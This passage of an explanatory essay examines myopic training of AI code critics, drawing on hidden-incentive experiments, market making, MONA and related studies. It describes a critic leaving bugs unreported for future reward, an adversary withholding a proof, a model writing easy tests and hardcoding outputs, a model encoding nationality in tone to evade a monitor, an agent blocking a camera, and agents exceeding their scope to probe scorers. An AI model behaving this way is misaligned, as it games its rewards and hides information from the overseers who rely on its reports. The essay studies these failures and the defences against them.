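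Training makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely, as it did with ATGen's tests. If the full explanation gets a reward of 1 and the bare report gets 0.8, training favours the explanation. The bare report may well lead to another confirmed bug next week, but the reward for that bug goes to the critique that reports it and doesn't make this week's bare report more likely.

When a critic is rewarded per review, the bugs that a bare report leaves behind don't lead training to favour such reports. That doesn't make the critic helpful. If the two reports earned the same, it might still write bare ones out of habit.

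Rewarding a critic only for the present review doesn't guarantee a myopic model. *MONA* points out that language models learn to write coherent paragraphs even though they are first trained only to predict the next word. A reward for the present review also won't remove longer-term aims the critic already has, unless those aims lower the reward.

Several changes to the set-up can make later outcomes count, or give the critic more influence over them:

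- If a review has many steps, such as opening files, running tests and writing a report, one reward at the end covers all of them. Training then favours early steps that make the final report more successful, even if one of those steps damages the program.
- If the critic keeps notes and developers add up its rewards over several reviews, leaving a bug for later becomes a move in one long episode. Notes alone don't create this reward, but they would help a critic that already had a plan to carry it out.
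- If the generator trains alongside the critic, the critic's reports affect which programs it will see later. A reward per review still ignores that influence.
- If one model writes the work and also checks it, a reward for the work can affect how it checks.

### Incentives that a learner doesn't notice

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "present" when some behaviour would improve a learner's performance, and "hidden" when the learner still wouldn't learn that behaviour. When a critic trains alongside its generator, an incentive to keep the generator faulty is present, but rewarding the critic for each review separately should keep it hidden. They worry that a seemingly harmless change to the training algorithm could reveal a hidden incentive.

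They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. There was no critic in the game, but its rewards fit the choice between a full explanation and a bare report:

| Previous review | Reward for a full explanation now | Reward for a bare report now |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | −0.5 | −1 |
| Bare report | 0.5 | 0 |

A full explanation earns the critic 0.5 more reward in the current review than a bare report would, whatever the critic did last time. It also lowers the critic's reward in the next review by 1, because the generator has improved. A critic that always explains therefore gets −0.5 per review, while one that always writes bare reports gets 0.

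Krueger and colleagues set the discount to zero, so that only the present reward counted. A simple algorithm that directly adjusts the probability of each action almost always learned to take the immediate gain. They then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. Large populations often learned to give up the immediate gain, even though the rewards and the discount had not changed.

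Something similar could happen to critics. Suppose a company trains 20 critics, each with its own generator, and every month copies the ones that scored the most points. Critics that write bare reports lose half a point per review, but their generators keep producing bugs worth a full point. The monthly selection therefore favours these critics, even though training within each month discourages bare reports. A company that chose the next version of its reviewer by counting accepted comments would be selecting in the same way.

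Copying after every round also had this effect, even though that left no time for a sacrifice to pay off before the next copying. Krueger and colleagues think this happens because a learner's choices are correlated from one round to the next. A learner that gives up the gain now probably did so in the last round too, so it is now getting the benefit of that earlier choice and looks like a good one to copy.

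They found the same pattern without any copying when they used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the reward of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, again with a discount of zero, the agent went on giving up the gain 80–90% of the time. The agent mostly tries each kind of report during a run of the same kind, when, in the table, bare reports earn 0 and full explanations earn −0.5. Bare reports can therefore look at least as good, although they are worse in every individual review.

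One remedy is to rotate the learners. If each critic moves to a different generator after every review, another critic benefits from any generator it leaves faulty. Rotation brought the behaviour close to its original level in most of the game's settings, though the behaviour still occurred up to 20% of the time with a small population and frequent copying. Rotation didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had sped up changes in users' interests.

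In the main version of the game, the agent's policy was a single number, the probability of one of two moves. The results show that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but they can't show how often a critic built on a language model would learn to keep its generator faulty.

### An adversary paid to change a prediction

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* proposes a system that works only if its critic is myopic. A predictor estimates how a human judge will answer a question after hearing the relevant arguments, and an adversary looks for arguments that change the estimate. For a yes-or-no question, training runs as follows:

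1. The predictor gives p_t, the probability that the judge will end up saying yes.
2. The adversary reads this and writes an argument.
3. The predictor gives a new probability, p_{t+1}, and the adversary earns |p_{t+1} − p_t|.
4. The two continue until the prediction stops changing or they run out of rounds. The judge then reads all the arguments and answers, and training moves the predictor's estimates towards that answer.

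Afterwards, the developers discard the adversary and use the predictor. The name comes from prediction markets, where a stable price means that nobody expects to profit from moving it. Hubinger reasons that if no argument can change the prediction, it should match what the judge would believe after hearing every argument. The judge might still be wrong, since a false argument may be more convincing than any true one.

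Suppose a predictor that is still learning gives a 60% probability that the original `largest` is correct. If the adversary reports that [-3, -1] fails, the prediction falls to 5% and the adversary earns 0.55. If it first points out that [2, 5] and [7] work, the prediction rises to 80%, and reporting the bug after that brings its total reward to 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.95. An adversary that adds up its rewards would therefore mislead the predictor first, while a myopic one compares only 0.55 with 0.2 and reports the bug straight away.

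An earlier proposal had the same difficulty. Katja Grace had suggested getting the truth from a liar by paying for any information that changes your mind. Paul Christiano eventually rejected the idea, because the liar would earn most by splitting the information into tiny pieces.

The predictor also has to be myopic. Its predictions can influence the judge, so a predictor that planned ahead might steer the judge towards whichever answer was easiest to predict.

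Hubinger counts market making's need for myopia as an advantage, partly because he thinks nearly every other safety proposal needs some form of it. In a debate between two models, each may plan several arguments ahead, but neither should aim to win other debates. Checking this means finding out whether a model's planning stops at the end of the debate. In market making, the adversary shouldn't plan beyond its present argument, so any planning over several steps is a warning sign. Hubinger expects such planning to be easier to detect than planning beyond the end of a debate, and suggests using the trained predictor to help people look for it.

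### One hundred coins

One of the commenters on the post doubted that a myopic adversary would tell the judge everything. Suppose there are 100 coins on a table, 60 of them heads. The predictor and the adversary can see them all, but the judge can look at only one at a time and has to estimate the number of heads. A sensible judge counts each unseen coin as half a head:

estimate = heads seen + ½ × coins not yet seen.

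The estimate starts at 50, and each coin shifts it by 0.5, up for a head and down for a tail.

Now suppose the adversary shows one randomly chosen coin in each of ten rounds. The predictor knows that there are 60 heads, but not which coins the judge will see. On average six of the ten will be heads, so the predictor expects the judge to finish on 6 + 45 = 51. Each coin then moves the predictor's estimate by a little less than 0.5, and the adversary earns more than 4 over the ten rounds.

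The adversary might also be able to prove the total all at once. Hubinger thought an argument could cite the predictor's own answers for each half of the coins, so the judge would only have to check the addition. The commenter objected that the judge would then be trusting answers it couldn't verify. If the adversary always gave this proof, the predictor would learn to say 60 from the start. Nothing would then change its prediction, so the adversary would get no reward. The adversary does better by withholding the proof and showing single coins, and the predictor ends up saying 51 when the true total is 60.

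The commenter argued that this requires no long-term planning, because once the predictor has adapted, the adversary gets a higher reward in every round. Hubinger replied that such an adversary isn't myopic in the sense he needs. His myopic adversary treats the predictor's current state as given. If the predictor's current estimate is 51, proving the total moves it by 9 and showing a coin moves it by about 0.5, so the adversary gives the proof. It would withhold the proof only if it considered how its own behavior had shaped what the predictor learned.

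Hubinger compares this with the distinction between causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, and evidential decision theory, which also counts what the action is evidence of. An agent that withholds the proof can reason that predictors expect agents like it to do so. In his view, such an agent could be deceptive even if it cared only about the present step.

The reply works as a definition, since 9 is much more than 0.5, but it leaves open whether training would produce this kind of adversary. Once the predictor says 60, every argument gets zero reward, so the adversary has no incentive to keep giving the proof. If the adversary drifts towards showing single coins, the predictor will drift towards 51, and the proof will be rewarded again. Training might cycle like this without settling. The commenter suspected that it wouldn't settle on the truth and suggested simulating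 the coins to find out.

The Q-learning runs are also a problem for the reply. Those agents had a discount of zero and still learned from the correlation between their present and past actions, which is close to what Hubinger wants to exclude. But he had recommended algorithms that adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and the one Krueger and colleagues tested almost always passed when they didn't add copying. He called this only "a good start" and wanted further checks on what the model had learned. A language model that can reason about its own training might work out the advantage of withholding without learning it from rewards, and that is harder to rule out by choosing an algorithm.

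Ordinary critics can have a similar incentive. Suppose a program has five bugs, the generator fixes only those the critic reports, and each review earns a reward of 1 if it contains at least one confirmed bug. Reporting all five together earns 1 in total, while reporting one per review earns 5. A myopic critic has no reason to spread the bugs out, but also none to report more than one. Rewarding each review for the share of known bugs it reports would give the critic a reason to report more.

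### Language models as traders

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried market making with two copies of a language model in *From Competition to Coordination*. The first copy answered a question with a probability and its reasons. The second, the trader, wrote one sentence meant to move that probability as far as possible, and the first copy answered again. The exchange continued until the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other, or for at most ten answers.

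Across 16 models and five sets of questions on facts, common sense and ethics, the final answers were often more accurate than the first ones. The Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the question set, and the 8-billion-parameter version gained 11 to 18. OpenAI's models averaged between a 1-point loss and a 2.7-point gain, and its two open models became less accurate on four of the five sets.

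The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from the trader's arguments, because a model might also have improved by rethinking its answer several times on its own. It also gives little evidence about the coins, because nobody trained the trader, so it had no rewards to add up. Its published prompt instructed it not to make up information and showed it only the latest answer, not its own earlier arguments. Gho and colleagues assumed good faith on both sides and left deceptive traders for later work.

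### A model that wrote easy tests for itself

*MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") provides stronger evidence from training. In its main experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for long code.

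Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct tests that were very easy to pass. For `largest`, such a set might contain ([0], 0), ([-3, 0], 0) and ([0, -1, -2], 0). All three are correct, but a program that always returns 0 passes them. The model earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that it never saw.

An example with invented scores shows why. The researchers gave the test-writing step a tenth of the weight of the programming step. Suppose thorough tests score 1.0 and easy ones 0.9, and the model's program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones.

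| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Easy | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the total reward from both steps, so it favours easy tests. The myopic method credits the first step only with the reward for the tests, so it favours thorough ones. The two methods use the same rewards and differ only in whether success in the second step can reinforce choices in the first.

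In ten training runs, the myopic model earned less reward than the ordinary one but wrote programs that did better on the separate tests. It sometimes tried easy tests during training but didn't learn to rely on them.

The result depended partly on the model that scored the tests. If easy and thorough tests had earned the same score, the myopic method would not have favoured either. David Lindner, who worked on the experiment, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the scoring model probably gave fuller tests somewhat higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. They had also told the model being trained to behave like a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

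The experiment shows the risk of making one model both generator and critic, which Code-A1 avoids by training two models. The ordinary model's interest reached beyond the step in which it wrote the tests, but it became a more lenient judge. A critic has a reason to miss faults if it is rewarded when the generator succeeds, and to preserve them if it is rewarded when the generator fails.

### Messages to a later step

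In a second experiment from *MONA*, a model passed information to itself in a form that a monitor didn't catch. It first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The data was designed so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, and the monitor penalised any mention of it. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model avoided mentioning nationality but described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions followed the tone. The myopic model didn't learn to do this.

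A critic that keeps notes could learn something similar if success in later reviews reinforced how it wrote its notes. For instance, it might word its notes on a correct function so that a later copy of the critic was more likely to report a bug there. A developer might find nothing false in the notes.

The problem came back when the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the reward for rewriting the application. Although the model in training was still myopic, it again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because its reward now included the result of the next step. The revision reward that Xi and colleagues gave their critic has the same weakness, because it too depends on what a fixed generator does next.

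### What the myopic method costs

Under the myopic method, a model never learns from distant results, so an overseer rewards each step according to how useful it looks for the rest of the task. The overseer judges this without seeing what happens next, so good strategies that the overseer can't recognise go unrewarded. *MONA* gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. Filan doubts the example, because the experts seemed to see the point of the move once they had thought about it.

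Lindner is fairly optimistic about this tradeoff. He often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself, so he expects people could train a model this way to do better research than they can do themselves. The same may apply to critics, because a developer can often see that a line of investigation is promising without having come up with it.

The method also does not prevent faults that fit within one step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test's input and returned the expected output. Similarly, a critic can invent a bug in a single report, so myopia does nothing to stop it from bluffing. The model also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. The researchers thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring instead.

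Heath's independent study, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), shows how hard it may be to replace a perfect overseer. It uses the small grid world of a third experiment, in which an agent should push one box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects this, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view can score twice. In the data released with the original experiment, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did this 91.5% of the time. The myopic agent never did, and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

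Those figures are for an overseer that knew exactly how useful each step was. Heath replaced it with models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best resulting agent never blocked the camera to score twice either, but it completed the task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million originally. The agent may have been too poorly trained to do anything well, including cheating, so this result is weak evidence about whether an imperfect overseer is safe.

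Filan also points out that an overseer who tries to predict results may approve a bad step if they foresee that it will bring a high reward but not how the reward comes about. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve the step, and one who sees that the reward comes about in a bad way will disapprove. Suppose a critic advises starting `m` at -1000, and its overseer has to predict how many confirmed bugs the critic will report over the next month. The overseer may correctly predict a high number and approve the advice, without noticing that the advice itself leaves a bug to find. An overseer who asked only whether the advice repairs the function would be safer. Lindner agrees that such failures are possible but thinks overseers would rarely foresee a reward without seeing how it comes about.

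### Critics that plan, run code and keep notes

Some faults are hard to find without several steps. The repaired `largest` is correct for any non-empty list, but another part of the project may pass it an empty one, such as the sales of a shop that has just opened. To catch this bug, a critic has to find every call to the function, work out which ones could pass an empty list, and run the program to confirm the crash. Tools for searching and running code made OpenAI's Codex reviewer more precise and more thorough. In a large project, the critic may also need notes on what it has already checked.

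Judging large, open-ended work therefore probably requires planning within a review. Developers could divide some of the work among short-lived critics, each with one narrow question, such as whether any caller can supply an empty list. But something still has to choose the questions and combine the answers, and every critic could miss a fault that depends on several parts of the project.

A critic can plan within one review without planning for the next. But once it plans at all, it is harder to tell where the planning stops, which is why Hubinger prefers models that don't plan. Planning also gives the critic more ways to influence its own score. In several evaluations in 2026, agents that companies had set to find vulnerabilities acted outside their permitted scope. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, concluded in August that the agents in one of these cases seemed mainly to be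 trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. A critic with tools could spend part of a review finding out what its validator accepts, and if this led to more accepted reports, a reward at the end of the review would reinforce it.

Developers can still keep some parts of myopia. One is a limit on each review, such as 50 commands or an hour of computing time. This rules out long schemes and keeps the record short enough for a person to read. But it doesn't change what the critic gains from a scheme that fits within the limit, and resetting `m` to 0 before reporting the bug takes only one command. Giving the critic read-only access to the project would prevent that scheme and barely hinder the review.

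Developers can also limit a critic by shortening its horizon in training. They credit each step with what happens in the next few steps, rather than the final result, and rely on an overseer's approval for the rest. In the grid world of *MONA*, longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera, but when the overseer's judgments were unreliable, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. The right horizon for a critic would depend on how well the overseer could judge an unfinished investigation.

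Developers can also delete the critic's notes after each review. The critic then has no record of the bug it left in `largest` last week, but the bug is still in the project, and a fresh copy of the critic can find it and earn the reward. If both copies tend to give the same poor advice, each benefits from bugs the other left, without any message between them, much as the agents in the prisoner's dilemma benefited from their own earlier moves. Deleting the notes also erases what the maintainers told the critic about intended behaviour, so it may report the same false bug again. Notes that the maintainers write themselves would preserve that information without giving the critic a way to leave messages.

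Rewarding the critic for one report only is the most important part to keep, because it addresses the incentive itself. The critic can still carry out long reviews, use tools and keep notes within a review, as long as no later report adds to its reward. Developers would also have to keep later results out of other decisions that shape the critic. If they choose between versions by how many bugs each finds in live projects, they favour versions whose advice leaves more bugs behind. They can avoid this by comparing all versions on the same fixed set of programs, which none of the critics could have influenced.
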